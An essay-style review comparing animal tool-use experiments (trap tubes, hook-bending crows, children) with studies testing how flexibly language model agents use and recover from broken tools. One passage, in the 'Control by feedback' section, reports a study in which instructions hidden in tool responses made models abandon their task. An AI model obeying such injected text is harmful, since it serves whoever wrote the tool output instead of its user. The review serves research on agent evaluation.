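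Learned tool use is not necessarily flexible. The review *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* argues that animals of various species can acquire their forms of tool use without copying others. But an animal that worked out a technique alone may still come to repeat it out of habit, as a rat may keep pressing a lever.

Training can also teach a language model either a fixed routine or flexible tool use. If every tool works in training, the model may learn to make a fixed sequence of calls regardless of the results. If some tools fail, the training can reward it for reading the error and trying something else. A tester can't determine which of these the model learned just from knowing that a developer trained the behaviour.

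### Breaking a model's tools

In the machine version of the interruption test, the tester changes, breaks or removes a tool while the model is working. In the closest published study, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), Xiong, Wang and colleagues took runs in which a model had completed a task correctly, cut them off partway, and added one faulty tool call with its result. A model then had to continue from there. The faulty call used an irrelevant tool, had no inputs, misnamed an input, or contained a wrong value. The table shows by how many percentage points the faulty call reduced the share of tasks completed, for four of the nine models.

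| | Irrelevant tool | No inputs | Misnamed input | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 (72B)** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 (70B)** | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| **InternLM2.5 (7B)** | 7.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 23.3 |

GPT-4o nearly always recovered from faults in tasks it would otherwise have finished. Xiong and colleagues write that most faults in the inputs lower scores by more than 12 points, but only 8 of the 27 results they list show a drop that large. The differences between kinds of fault are more informative. Qwen2.5 lost almost nothing after a call with no inputs, but 13 points after a wrong value. A call with no inputs will often return an error message, whereas a wrong value can return a normal-looking answer to the wrong question. The model can recover from that only by comparing the answer with what it needed. The 7B version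 of Qwen2.5, a tenth of the size, lost 13.6 points to wrong values, so the larger size barely helped.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current ones recover. Unlike in the wasp experiment, the tools still worked, and the model was continuing a run that another model may have started, including a mistake it had not made itself.

Recovery is easier when a model already has information about how its tools behave. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model try out a set of tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, before it started any tasks. They stored the tools' raw responses and gave the model up to three relevant excerpts at each step. On 800 tasks of several exchanges each, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's completion rate from 41.75% to 49.75% and increased the text it processed by 9%. Two rival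 methods reached 48.38%, which is not significantly lower, but at least doubled the amount of text.

An animal that pokes at an unfamiliar object before using it may be trying to learn what the object does. The improvement here is not evidence that the model was doing the same, because the procedure made it explore. In a follow-up experiment, calling functions at random, without exploration goals, kept 83% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing what the tools return, and little from choosing what to investigate.

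A quarter of the 800 tasks lacked a function the model needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 31.5% of these without the excerpts, compared with 54% of the ordinary tasks. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to removing a tool, although a tool that is missing when the model needs it differs from one that disappears after it has worked. Mao and colleagues also describe a loop much like the wasp's. On one missing-function task, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that they had trained further kept reading an empty file and never moved on to the later steps. The same model finished the task without the sandbox excerpts, so whether a model gets stuck can depend on what else is in its prompt.

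### Unneeded tools and irrelevant changes

A flexible tool user should also not use a tool when it doesn't need one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models in 18 simulated environments, using easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy task might be adding 20 and 20, and a hard one multiplying numbers in the trillions. All six models used tools more than they needed to. Llama 3.3 (70B), for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

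Calling a calculator to add 20 and 20 is not necessarily inflexible, since under the default instructions models had not been told that calls were costly. Their behavior when they were told this is a better test. They made fewer calls, but often dropped useful ones too. Qwen3-4B lost about 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call per task that it saved. Llama 3.3 (70B) was an exception, and lost only half a point per saved call on the hard tasks.

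Sun and colleagues then looked inside the models for information about whether a task needed a tool. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, and trained a simple classifier to predict this label from the model's internal activations just before it started to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier gave the first a higher score 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also worked within each level of difficulty, so it was not just separating tasks with large numbers from tasks with small ones.

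A cautious description is that the models contain information about when to call tools, but this information does not reliably control their calls. The paper's title goes further and describes the models as knowing when to call tools. An animal whose behavior did not reliably reflect such information would fail the test, even if a brain scan clearly showed that it had registered the difference. When the researchers used the classifier to start the model's answer with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The model and classifier together are more flexible than the model alone, but part of that flexibility comes from the classifier.

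Models can also vary their tool use for bad reasons. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave models memories about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. The memory could lead the model to choose a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

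Across 105 such scenarios, memories of this kind shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, depending on which of eight models was running. Neutral memories shifted 5% to 12%. These rates are a worst case, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. They also swapped in memories written for other scenarios, to check whether the models were only picking up words that the memories shared with the tool's settings. With the swapped memories, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

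Nothing was wrong with the tool in these scenarios, but the model changed its settings with the user's taste in novels, which does not affect whether a catalogue needs checking. Using different settings on different occasions is therefore not enough to show flexibility. Veronika's choices count as flexible because they depended on the part of her body she was scratching, which affects what will work. A test for changes of technique has to vary both relevant and irrelevant features, and a flexible subject should respond only to the relevant ones.

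### Three ways to handle a broken tool

Suppose three systems each have to add up a month's rainfall at a weather station, using a function that returns one day's reading at a time. After each system has retrieved ten days' readings, the tester changes the function so that it accepts only dates written as 2026-03-11. Calls in the old format, 11/03/2026, now return "invalid date".

One system is an ordinary program whose programmer wrote a rule to wait ten seconds after any error and send the same call again, up to five times. It sends the date in the old format five more times and stops. Another system uses a language model that generates the same call after every error until the harness cuts it off. The third uses a model that reads the error message, tries the other format, gets the reading for the eleventh and continues without fetching the first ten days again.

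The table shows how they might handle this and three other faults.

| Fault | Retry loop | Repeating model | Diagnosing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The function is down for a few seconds** | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| **It needs a new date format** | Stops after five retries | Repeats until cut off | Changes the format |
| **It no longer exists** | Stops after five retries | Repeats until cut off | Finds the station's published table |
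| **It returns another station's readings** | Adds them up | Adds them up | Notices if it checks the station's name |

A short outage doesn't distinguish the systems, because repeating the call is the right response to it. On the other faults, the repeating model does no better than the retry loop. It could in principle generate any call, but that ability doesn't make it flexible if failure never prompts it to try a different one.

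The new date format is a better test, but the programmer could pass it by adding one line that tries the other format after an "invalid date" error. A tester therefore needs several faults that require different repairs, including some that the designer is unlikely to have foreseen. This is harder to arrange for a language model, because its training text probably includes thousands of people fixing date formats. The last fault is the hardest because it produces no error message, and it resembles the wrong values that lowered Qwen2.5's score by 13 points.

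The tester also has to check that the model made the repair, and not a harness that converts dates automatically.

### Control by feedback

A system that passes a varied set of these tests uses feedback from its last action to determine the next, and it can change its method while working toward the same result. Passing therefore rules out a fixed routine, at least for the kinds of fault tested. It also meets part of the definition of an agent, since the system changes its actions when the causes of an outcome change.

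A system can use feedback control without having a goal of its own. A thermostat turns the heating back on when someone opens a window, but it aims at 20 degrees only because a person set it to. The diagnosing model also kept working towards the rainfall total, but the user had asked for it. Its recovery would look the same whether it wanted the result, was only carrying out the user's request, or had learned in training to get past errors of every kind. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to change whether the result is worth having, as outcome devaluation experiments do.

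Failing the test does not rule out a goal either. Someone locked out of their house may try the same key five times because they want to get in.

Another experiment by Xiong and colleagues shows how easily a model's apparent goal can change. They hid instructions in a tool's response telling the model to drop its task and do something else, such as explain Newton's laws of motion. GPT-4o did the new task in 26% of cases and InternLM2.5 (7B) in 51%. In those cases the models responded to what the tool returned, but their aim came from whoever had written the tool's response. So even if a model had recovered perfectly from errors in its original task, that would have been weak evidence that it held the task as a goal of its own. It might still have a more general goal, such as following the latest instruction, but breaking its tools would not reveal that.

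## Does the user understand how the tool works? The trap-tube task

An animal may change its method after a failure without understanding why the method failed. Comparative psychologists therefore also study the choices an animal makes before anything goes wrong. In the trap-tube task, an animal loses the food if it uses the tool from the wrong side. If it picks the right side in versions of the task it has never seen, it may be working out what the tool will do.

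### The tube and the trap

The apparatus is a transparent horizontal tube with food inside, too far from either end for the animal to reach. A hole in the middle of the tube leads down into a small closed container, the trap. The food lies just to one side of the hole. The animal has a stick thin enough to fit inside the tube. If it inserts the stick at the end farther from the food, the stick passes over the trap and pushes the food out of the other end, but if it uses the nearer end, it pushes the food into the trap.

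Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli published the first study with this apparatus in 1994. Only one of their four capuchin monkeys learned to choose the correct end reliably. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes two typical errors in capuchins: choosing a stick whose shape won't fit and pushing from the side that sends the food into the trap.

The successful monkey may have understood that food falls into holes, or she may have learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the food and ignored the trap. To find out which, Visalberghi and Limongelli turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upwards and could no longer catch the food. Either end now worked, but the monkey kept using the farther one, which suggested that she was following the rule about distance.

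In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), Daniel Povinelli reported that a chimpanzee that had learned the task also kept avoiding the harmless trap. He concluded that chimpanzees notice which events go together and act on these patterns, but do not explain them by things they cannot observe, such as gravity and force.

### Why people avoid the harmless trap too

In 2005, Silva and colleagues gave trap problems to adult humans, who also tended to avoid the trap when it was harmless. Adults know that food doesn't fall upwards, so continuing to avoid the trap can't show that an animal lacks this knowledge. Using the farther end still delivers the food every time, so neither a monkey nor a person has any reason to change methods.

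In a better version of the task, a wrong choice loses the food. Amanda Seed and colleagues gave this version to eight rooks in 2006. Rooks do not habitually use tools in the wild. The tube had two traps, one on each side of the food, and only one of them could catch it. The stick was already in place, so the bird only had to choose which way to pull. A bird that treated all traps alike would lose the food about half the time. Seven of the eight rooks learned to pull the right way.

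The working trap looked the same throughout this training, so the rooks could have learned to avoid it by its appearance. Seed and colleagues then built two tubes without it. Each contained the two previously harmless designs, but other changes to the tube meant that the rooks could now get the food out in only one direction. Only one of the seven rooks solved both. *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* suggests that rooks may have solved their initial task with a rule based on an arbitrary cue. That is plausible for the other six, but less so for the one that solved both tubes.

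### Transfer tests with crows

A transfer test takes a task the subject has learned and changes either the surface cues or the causal problem, while keeping the other the same. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews a series of these tests that Taylor and colleagues published in 2009. Six New Caledonian crows began the experiment, and three learned the original trap tube. The table shows how those three did on later versions.

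| Version | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain tube** | No irrelevant cues, such as the hole's blue rim | Solved |
| **Inverted tube** | The trap was on top and harmless | Passed |
| **Trap table** | It looked very different, but food could still fall into a hole | Solved |
| **Two holes** | Only one hole had a base and so worked as a trap | Failed |

The crows' success on the trap table is the most impressive of these results, because great apes using tools often have trouble transferring from the tube to the table. A crow that had learned only to avoid a blue rim, or to pull from a particular end of a tube, would not have known what to do on the table. Taylor concludes that the crows had formed an abstract category of surfaces with holes.

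The two-hole tube shows the limits of that category. A crow that understood why the original hole trapped food should have paid attention to the base, which catches the food. These crows could not switch from avoiding holes to avoiding bases. Taylor takes this as evidence that they knew how food behaves near a hole but did not infer that gravity was the cause.

A different task produced a similar pattern. Crows that had pushed a platform with their beaks to release food went on to drop stones on it when it was out of reach. In a later experiment, they could choose between objects heavy enough to trigger the platform and objects that were too light. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy ones. They seem to have understood that something had to touch the platform, but not that the object had to hit it hard enough.

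Animals can fail these tasks for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Great apes did much better on the trap tube when they could pull the food towards them rather than push it away, although the trap worked the same way. Seed and colleagues found in 2009 that chimpanzees could solve a trap problem that did not require a tool. Parrots have failed most attempts at the trap tube, and *Recent developments in parrot cognition* suggests that simple habits, such as always choosing the same side, might hide any understanding they have.

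Accounts also disagree on whether New Caledonian crows pass the inverted-tube control. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) lists them among the animals that kept avoiding the harmless trap, but Taylor, who ran the 2009 experiments, reports that they passed.

### Can more versions settle it?

Povinelli no longer thinks that such experiments, including his own, can show understanding. *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. First-order knowledge concerns relations that an animal can perceive, such as the way unsupported food drops. Higher-order knowledge explains these relations using concepts such as gravity or weight, which apply in many situations that look nothing alike.

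Povinelli and Henley point out that the higher-order system cannot work alone, because an animal that reasons about gravity must also perceive the food, the hole and the movement of one towards the other. They argue that these perceptions are already enough to produce the right choice. If so, a right choice never requires the concept of gravity, and no pattern of right choices can show that the animal has it.

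They illustrate this with seven chimpanzees who had taken part in hundreds of studies. The chimpanzees had to pull in a block of wood with food on it, using a rope that ran round a peg on the block. When the rope was a closed loop, they succeeded on every trial. When it was untied, pulling one end drew the rope off the peg, so they had to hold both ends. Two succeeded on the first trial and one on the second, but by the fourth trial five of the seven had mastered the problem.

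Learning this fast could mean that the chimpanzees understood how force passes from the rope to the block, or only that they learned that the block moves when they pull two lengths of rope and stays put when they pull one. Povinelli and Henley say that even perfect performance from the first trial would not have ruled out the second explanation, because the chimpanzees had almost twenty years of experience with ropes and similar objects. A new task has to be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, but unfamiliar enough that past experience can't explain its success. Povinelli and Henley know of no principled way to find the level of familiarity that meets both conditions.

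Defenders of transfer tests can reply that each test rules out particular explanations, even if some perceptual explanation always remains. "Avoid the blue rim" cannot explain success on the plain tube, and "use the farther end of the tube" cannot explain success on the table. "Avoid holes" explains both successes and correctly predicts failure with two holes. Taylor proposes smaller steps, using several versions of one task. The first would require an inference about a hidden object, the next about a hidden cause such as a person behind a screen, and the last about a cause that nobody can observe, such as gravity. If an animal passed the first two and failed the last, the apparatus would probably not be the reason.

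Povinelli and Henley would answer that this series still doesn't show that the tool user has a concept of gravity. The dispute has continued over an experiment in which crows seemed to judge objects' weight by watching them move in the wind. Henley uses a method from Povinelli's *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020) to ask whether the birds needed a concept of weight or only a memory of how much effort it takes to lift things.

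Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. Transfer tests can show which features of a problem control an animal's choices and how widely its knowledge applies. They probably can't prove that the animal has a concept like ours, but a test for agency doesn't need to. An agent has to change its actions when the causes of an outcome change, and sensitivity to causes it can perceive may be enough for this. Povinelli and Henley themselves say that first-order knowledge allows animals to engage in intelligent, goal-directed behaviour.

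Understanding how a tool works is not sufficient for agency either. A physics simulator could calculate where the food in a trap tube will go, whichever end the stick enters and whether or not the tube is inverted, but it has no goal of getting the food.

### Hide-and-seek and a simulated trap tube

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that language models and game-playing systems both rely on gradual, error-driven learning of the kind associationists described, though within architectures that associationists never envisaged. People sometimes dismiss what machines do as mere association, but if Rothschild is right, a tester can infer little about what a system can do from the fact that it learned by association. The tester still has to find out how far its learning carries over to new problems.

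In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, and neither earned any for touching the objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers to climb over the walls using ramps, and the hiders to lock the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers eventually found they could ride on top of a box, because the simulator let them move themselves even when they were not on the floor.

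These strategies show that reward for an outcome can produce tool use that nobody designed. They don't show what the players understood about ramps, since the players developed each strategy through practice in the same world where they used it. Baker and colleagues did test transfer to other tasks, including some on memory and construction. On some of these tasks, but not all, the hide-and-seek players did better than players trained from scratch.

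Wenke and colleagues built a trap tube for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. Their version is a grid of 12 by 12 squares containing a tool, a tube, a trap, an exit and food. The program moves around the grid, grasps the tool and uses it to get the food out. It receives a reward only if it reaches the food within 50 steps.

An ordinary learning program never solved even the basic task in five training runs. With an added reward for exploring, it solved the task in all five runs, after an average of about 102,000 attempts. When Wenke and colleagues changed the task, the program with the exploration reward failed every time, except when the changed version happened to be identical to the original.

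Wenke and colleagues made three types of change to the task. A perceptual transfer altered positions, sizes and orientations. A structural transfer altered the colours of the tool, trap, tube, exit and ground. A symbolic transfer made the tool look like another object, such as the trap. In a second experiment, they trained programs on tasks with all three types of change, then tested them on each type separately and in combination.

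| Change from the basic task | Ordinary program | With reward for exploring |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptual** | 0% | 2% |
| **Structural** | 0% | 0% |
| **Symbolic** | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| **Perceptual and symbolic** | 7% | 29.7% |
| **All three** | 4.4% | 24.4% |

Wenke and colleagues took these categories from Seed and colleagues, who had described them as progressively more abstract. On that view, the symbolic tasks should have been the hardest, but the programs did best on them, possibly because the layout stayed the same and a memorised series of moves could still work whatever the tool looked like. More strangely, adding a symbolic change to a perceptual one raised success from 2% to 29.7%. Wenke and colleagues do not explain this result, which is a good reason not to read the percentages as a scale of understanding.

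In the structural version, the trap and the exit always face each other across the tube, and when their colours are random, a program may be unable to tell them apart without trying one. It can therefore fail because it explores badly or forgets what it tried, even if it could learn how traps work. None of the three changes makes the trap harmless, so this study has no equivalent of the inverted tube.

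### Language models with virtual bodies and improvised tools

The Animal-AI Testbed contains 900 tasks inspired by animal experiments, set in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The tasks form ten levels, from fetching visible food to using tools that make something else happen. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three language models control of a player in this arena. The models received pictures and wrote short commands such as "Go" and "Turn", followed by a distance or an angle. They attempted 40 of the tasks, which 59 children aged 6 to 10 had already done.

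Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed some tasks on the first two levels, but almost none on the level with tools. The children did better on every level. The models also never beat the ten best entries from a 2019 competition, all trained for this environment.

The low scores on tool tasks are almost no evidence about whether the models understand tools. The models often lined themselves up with the food, narrowly missed it and had to turn back. They saw only one picture after each series of commands, so a model that turned all the way around could fail to see food to its side. They also had at most 30 turns to write commands. A system that struggles to walk up to food will fail a tool task whatever it understands about tools, as a crow would if it couldn't hold the stick. These models are also more than two years old.

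*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) removed the problem of movement by asking questions in words. In each of 20 problems, the usual tool was missing and the subject had to choose a substitute. For example, someone without oven mittens has to take a hot cake out of the oven using a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a beach towel. The lid and the hat are associated with kitchens, but the towel is the one that will protect their hands. Gjerde and colleagues wrote new problems so that the answers would not be in the models' training text.

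This is close to a transfer test, because familiar associations and the objects' physical properties suggest different answers. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in the second of two experiments, which had nearly 300 human participants. The harder version added five wrong options.

| | Four options | Nine options | Four options as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
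| **GPT-4o** | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| **GPT-4o, told to assess each option first** | 86.0 | Not tested | 83.0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 46.7 | 35.3 | Not tested |

When GPT-4o assessed each option before choosing, it did about as well as people. Newer models also gave more relevant written answers. When asked for a replacement for a broom, GPT-3.5 rejected a wig because it is not a cleaning tool, while GPT-4o answered that the wig's strands could work like bristles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with pictures, which may reflect trouble recognising the objects rather than trouble working out what they can do.

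Both GPT models did very badly on one problem that 80% of people got right, which was how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The intended answer was a ruler, but the models preferred a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may take experience of handling rulers to know that they are thin and hard enough to cut soft food. But a peeler has a blade, so the models' choice seems to be weak evidence that the problem requires physical experience.

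The study is good evidence that models can select objects by relevant properties when the obvious associations are misleading. But the models only named an object, and nothing happened if they were wrong, whereas an animal that fails the trap-tube task loses the food.

### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would pursue an object that had lost its use. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move one square at a time through grids with walls towards a goal square. They showed it the whole grid as text and told it to use as few steps as possible.

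They first checked that the model could do the basic task. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It was always right when there were no walls, but only two-thirds of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These are easy transfer tests, because the original grids were random and a rotated one is much like any other. The result mainly shows that the model had no strong preference for a direction.

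Arghal and colleagues then added a key, which the model picked up automatically by moving onto its square. In one type of grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another, they removed the door, so the key did nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves it made that were not on a shortest route, 75% were towards the key.

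The third type of grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conclude that it was biased towards the key. They conjecture that the task in the prompt was competing with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. This conjecture is a version of the extrapolation explanation.

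The third grid has the same weakness as the inverted trap tube. Avoiding the harmless trap didn't make the monkey's route to the reward any worse, and neither did the model's move towards a key it no longer needed. The model had been told to take the fewest steps, and the path with the key met that requirement. It could have understood that there was no door and taken the key anyway, as a person playing a game might. The instructions encouraged this, since they explained how keys and doors worked whether or not the grid had a door.

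The model may not have had much of a bias. An unbiased model should take each path about half the time only if it has no other reason to favour one of them. Arghal and colleagues ran matching grids without a key, which could have settled this, but they do not report how often the model took the same path there. They report that the model succeeded less often with the key (71.4%) than without it (75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, a difference of four points could easily be chance.

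The grid with no door is more informative, because leaving the shortest route does waste steps there. But about 97% of moves were still on a shortest route, so only about 2% were wasted steps towards the key. Arghal and colleagues also don't say how many of the pickups happened on a shortest route.

A better test would place the useless key one, three or six squares off the shortest path and record how often the model collects it at each distance. If the model has only a mild preference for keys, it should stop collecting them when the detour gets long. If it keeps making long detours, it either misunderstands what the key does or values having it for some other reason.

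The same applies to ordinary software. Suppose a coding model copies every file before converting it, because the conversion program overwrites the original. The tester then swaps in a program that leaves the original alone, and documents the change. If the model keeps copying small files, that is very weak evidence that it hasn't taken account of the change, because a copy takes a fraction of a second and might be useful. The evidence is much stronger if the model keeps copying when each file takes an hour to copy and the user needs the results in ten minutes.

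### Looking for a map inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for explanations of the model's choices in its internal activations. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each grid square from these activations. The best probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, but was much less accurate about walls.

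If the model's internal map is inaccurate, a move that looks like a mistake may be sensible according to that map. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right on the map the probe recovered. They infer that many failures came from poor information about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a useful idea, but the evidence for it is limited. In most conditions, the true grid predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did, which is odd if the model was following that map. The probe may have recovered the map badly. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as correct. They don't report how many wrong moves would fit a map by chance.

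Another set of probes tested whether the model had planned its moves. The best probe predicted the next step 41.5% of the time from activations before the model reasoned about a move, and 66.5% of the time from activations afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. From the earlier activations, it predicted the first five steps exactly in 7.3% of cases. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but far too low to show that the model had usually planned a detailed route.

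Information that a probe can read does not necessarily affect what the model does, as Sun and colleagues found with tool calls. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at a time never altered the chosen move in 456 attempts. Changing all the layers at once always did, but that replaces nearly everything the model has computed about the grid at those points in the text, so the result doesn't show that a map or a plan caused the change.

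Probes could still help explain why the model fetched the key, which its behaviour alone does not show. Arghal and colleagues did not examine what the model represented about the key or the door. If a probe found a representation of a door when the grid had none, and removing that representation stopped the model from fetching the key, that would be good evidence that the model had misunderstood the grid. If the model represented the grid correctly and still fetched the key, the explanation would have to be a habit or a preference.

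## Making a tool

Psychologists have often treated making a tool as better evidence of thought than using one, because a toolmaking animal starts with material that doesn't work yet. It seems to need some idea of the finished tool to choose the right changes and know when to stop, and none of those changes brings any food until the tool works. An animal that finds a stick can instead compare it with the gap it has to reach across and drop it if it is too short.

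This inference may not hold, because a fixed routine in which each step triggers the next could also produce a finished tool, without the animal having any idea where the steps lead. The most famous experiment on tool making seemed to rule out this explanation, but fourteen years later it turned out that it had not.

### Detaching, trimming, reshaping and combining

Animals make tools in several ways, most of which have rough counterparts in software.

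| | Animal example | Software counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Detaching** | A crow pulls a side branch off a shrub | Copying one function out of a large program |
| **Trimming** | A rook snaps the twigs off a stick so that it fits into a tube | Deleting the steps of a script that a task doesn't need |
| **Reshaping** | A crow bends a wire into a hook | Changing a script to accept another date format |
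| **Combining** | A crow pushes a stick into a hollow tube to make a longer pole | Feeding the output of one program into another |

The trimming example comes from Scientific American's *Rooks make hooks (and other tools) in labs, but not in wild*. Making one tool can require several of these methods. In *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015) recorded 85 sequences in which 18 crows made hooked sticks. The birds first freed a forked piece of stem with two cuts, a cut and a pull, or a single pull, then worked on it before using it.

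A script that a model writes from scratch doesn't fit any of the four rows, because the model has no object to start from. The nearest thing to raw material is the programming language.

### Betty's hooks

In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) tested whether two captive crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away. The female, Betty, then bent the straight wire into a hook and used it to lift the bucket.

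The researchers then gave the birds only a straight piece of garden wire. In ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire into a hook and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the wire still straight. Another seven trials did not count because a bird dropped the wire into the pipe and could not retrieve it. Betty nearly always tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average, before bending it.

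Betty's only known experience with pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. She had seen and used ready-made wire hooks, so she did not have to invent the shape, but she had never seen anyone bend one. Weir and colleagues thought her method was unlikely to work on natural materials, so it did not seem to be a habit from the wild.

The method does work on natural materials. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) reported that 10 of the 18 wild-caught crows in the hooked-stick experiment bent the shafts of their tools. Most held the stick under a foot and pulled or twisted it with the bill. One bird wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. The researchers later confirmed that crows also bend tools in the wild, where Betty had lived until she was caught as a young bird.

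The wild crows carve the hook from the joint where two stems meet, and bend the stick only to add some curvature to the shaft. Because the stems are springy, a crow has to flex one well beyond its final shape. The same force leaves a pronounced bend in soft wire, so Betty could have made a hook by treating the wire as she would a stick.

Rutz and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation, and do not rule out that Betty had some understanding of the task. A routine for bending explains how Betty could make the hook, but not why she made it when she did. Her attempts with the straight wire suggest that she noticed it was not working, but a bird that bends any tool it has trouble with would behave the same way. Rutz and colleagues point out that a simple control would have helped: a task in which the wire did not need bending.

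A follow-up experiment came close to that control. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, Weir and Kacelnik (2006) gave Betty aluminium strips, and she had to bend some and straighten others. She developed new techniques for bending them, and made the right change in four of five trials that required straightening. This is hard to explain as a habit of adding curvature. But in five of her first ten trials with the strips, she tried to lift the bucket with the end she had not modified, which would be surprising if she clearly understood what the hook was for.

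### The same task with other species

The case for invention is stronger in a species that has no bending routine. In 2009, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave the hook task to four rooks, and all of them made hooks. Rooks don't seem to use tools in the wild, and these had grown up in captivity. *Tool use and the evolution of intelligence* (Bownds, 2009) summarises Bird and Emery's suggestion that representing tools may be a general cognitive ability and not a specialised adaptation. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Emery called the rooks' performance the first unambiguous evidence of animal insight, because they made a hook on their first trial.

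"Unambiguous" was too strong. Other researchers asked whether rewards for earlier, simpler behaviour had gradually shaped the hook making. Bird and Emery replied, in an exchange quoted in Bownds's *Insightful problem solving in birds* (2009), that shaping alone could not explain a behaviour as new as making a hook. Their reply answers the question about shaping well, but rooks also build nests out of twigs, and pulling and twisting the twigs may have prepared them to bend wire.

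Goffin's cockatoos have less inherited help with toolmaking than corvids, since they nest in existing holes and do not habitually use tools. Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017), in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, tested 13 of them. None made a hook on the first trial, but three eventually did. One of these, Moneypenny, had never used a ready-made hook and first succeeded in her ninth session. The cockatoos were slower than the corvids, which suggests that predispositions may account for some of the corvids' speed.

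Orangutans complicate that pattern. They use tools in the wild but don't habitually make hooks. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports that two of five orangutans bent wire into a hook on their first trial. The orangutans had watched a person wrap the wire round a pen beforehand, so they could have learned that it keeps its shape. When the researchers fixed the bucket down with Velcro, so that a shallow hook would slip off the handle, the successful orangutans bent the wire more steeply.

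### Why young children fail

Human children find the hook task surprisingly hard. In Beck, Apperly and colleagues' *Making tools isn't child's play* (2011), children aged 4 to 7 chose a hook over a straight tool when both were available, but 3- to 5-year-olds consistently failed to make one. Laumer and colleagues put the success rate in such studies at about 5% for children under five and about 50% for eight-year-olds.

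*Why do Children Lack the Flexibility to Innovate Tools?* (Cutting, Apperly and Beck, 2011) distinguishes manufacturing a tool after instruction or an example from innovating one without either. Almost every child could manufacture a hook after watching an adult bend one. The researchers suspect that innovation is difficult because the problem is "ill-structured": the child knows that a bucket is at the bottom of a tube and needs to come out, but has to work out all the steps in between.

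By this definition, Betty and the rooks were manufacturing tools, since they had already used hooks. In *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation*, Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017) gave some children the same experience by first letting them lift the bucket with a ready-made hook. The table shows how many then made their own hook on the first trial.

| | Had not used a hook | Had used a hook |
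|---|---|---|
| **Ages 4 and 5** | 0 of 13 | 9 of 15 |
| **Ages 6 and 7** | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

None of the younger children had solved the task, but most did after a few seconds with a finished hook. Evidently, much of the difficulty is in knowing what the answer looks like. Language models' training text contains many finished programs, so on most coding tasks the models resemble the children who had used the hook, though perhaps not those who had watched an adult make one.

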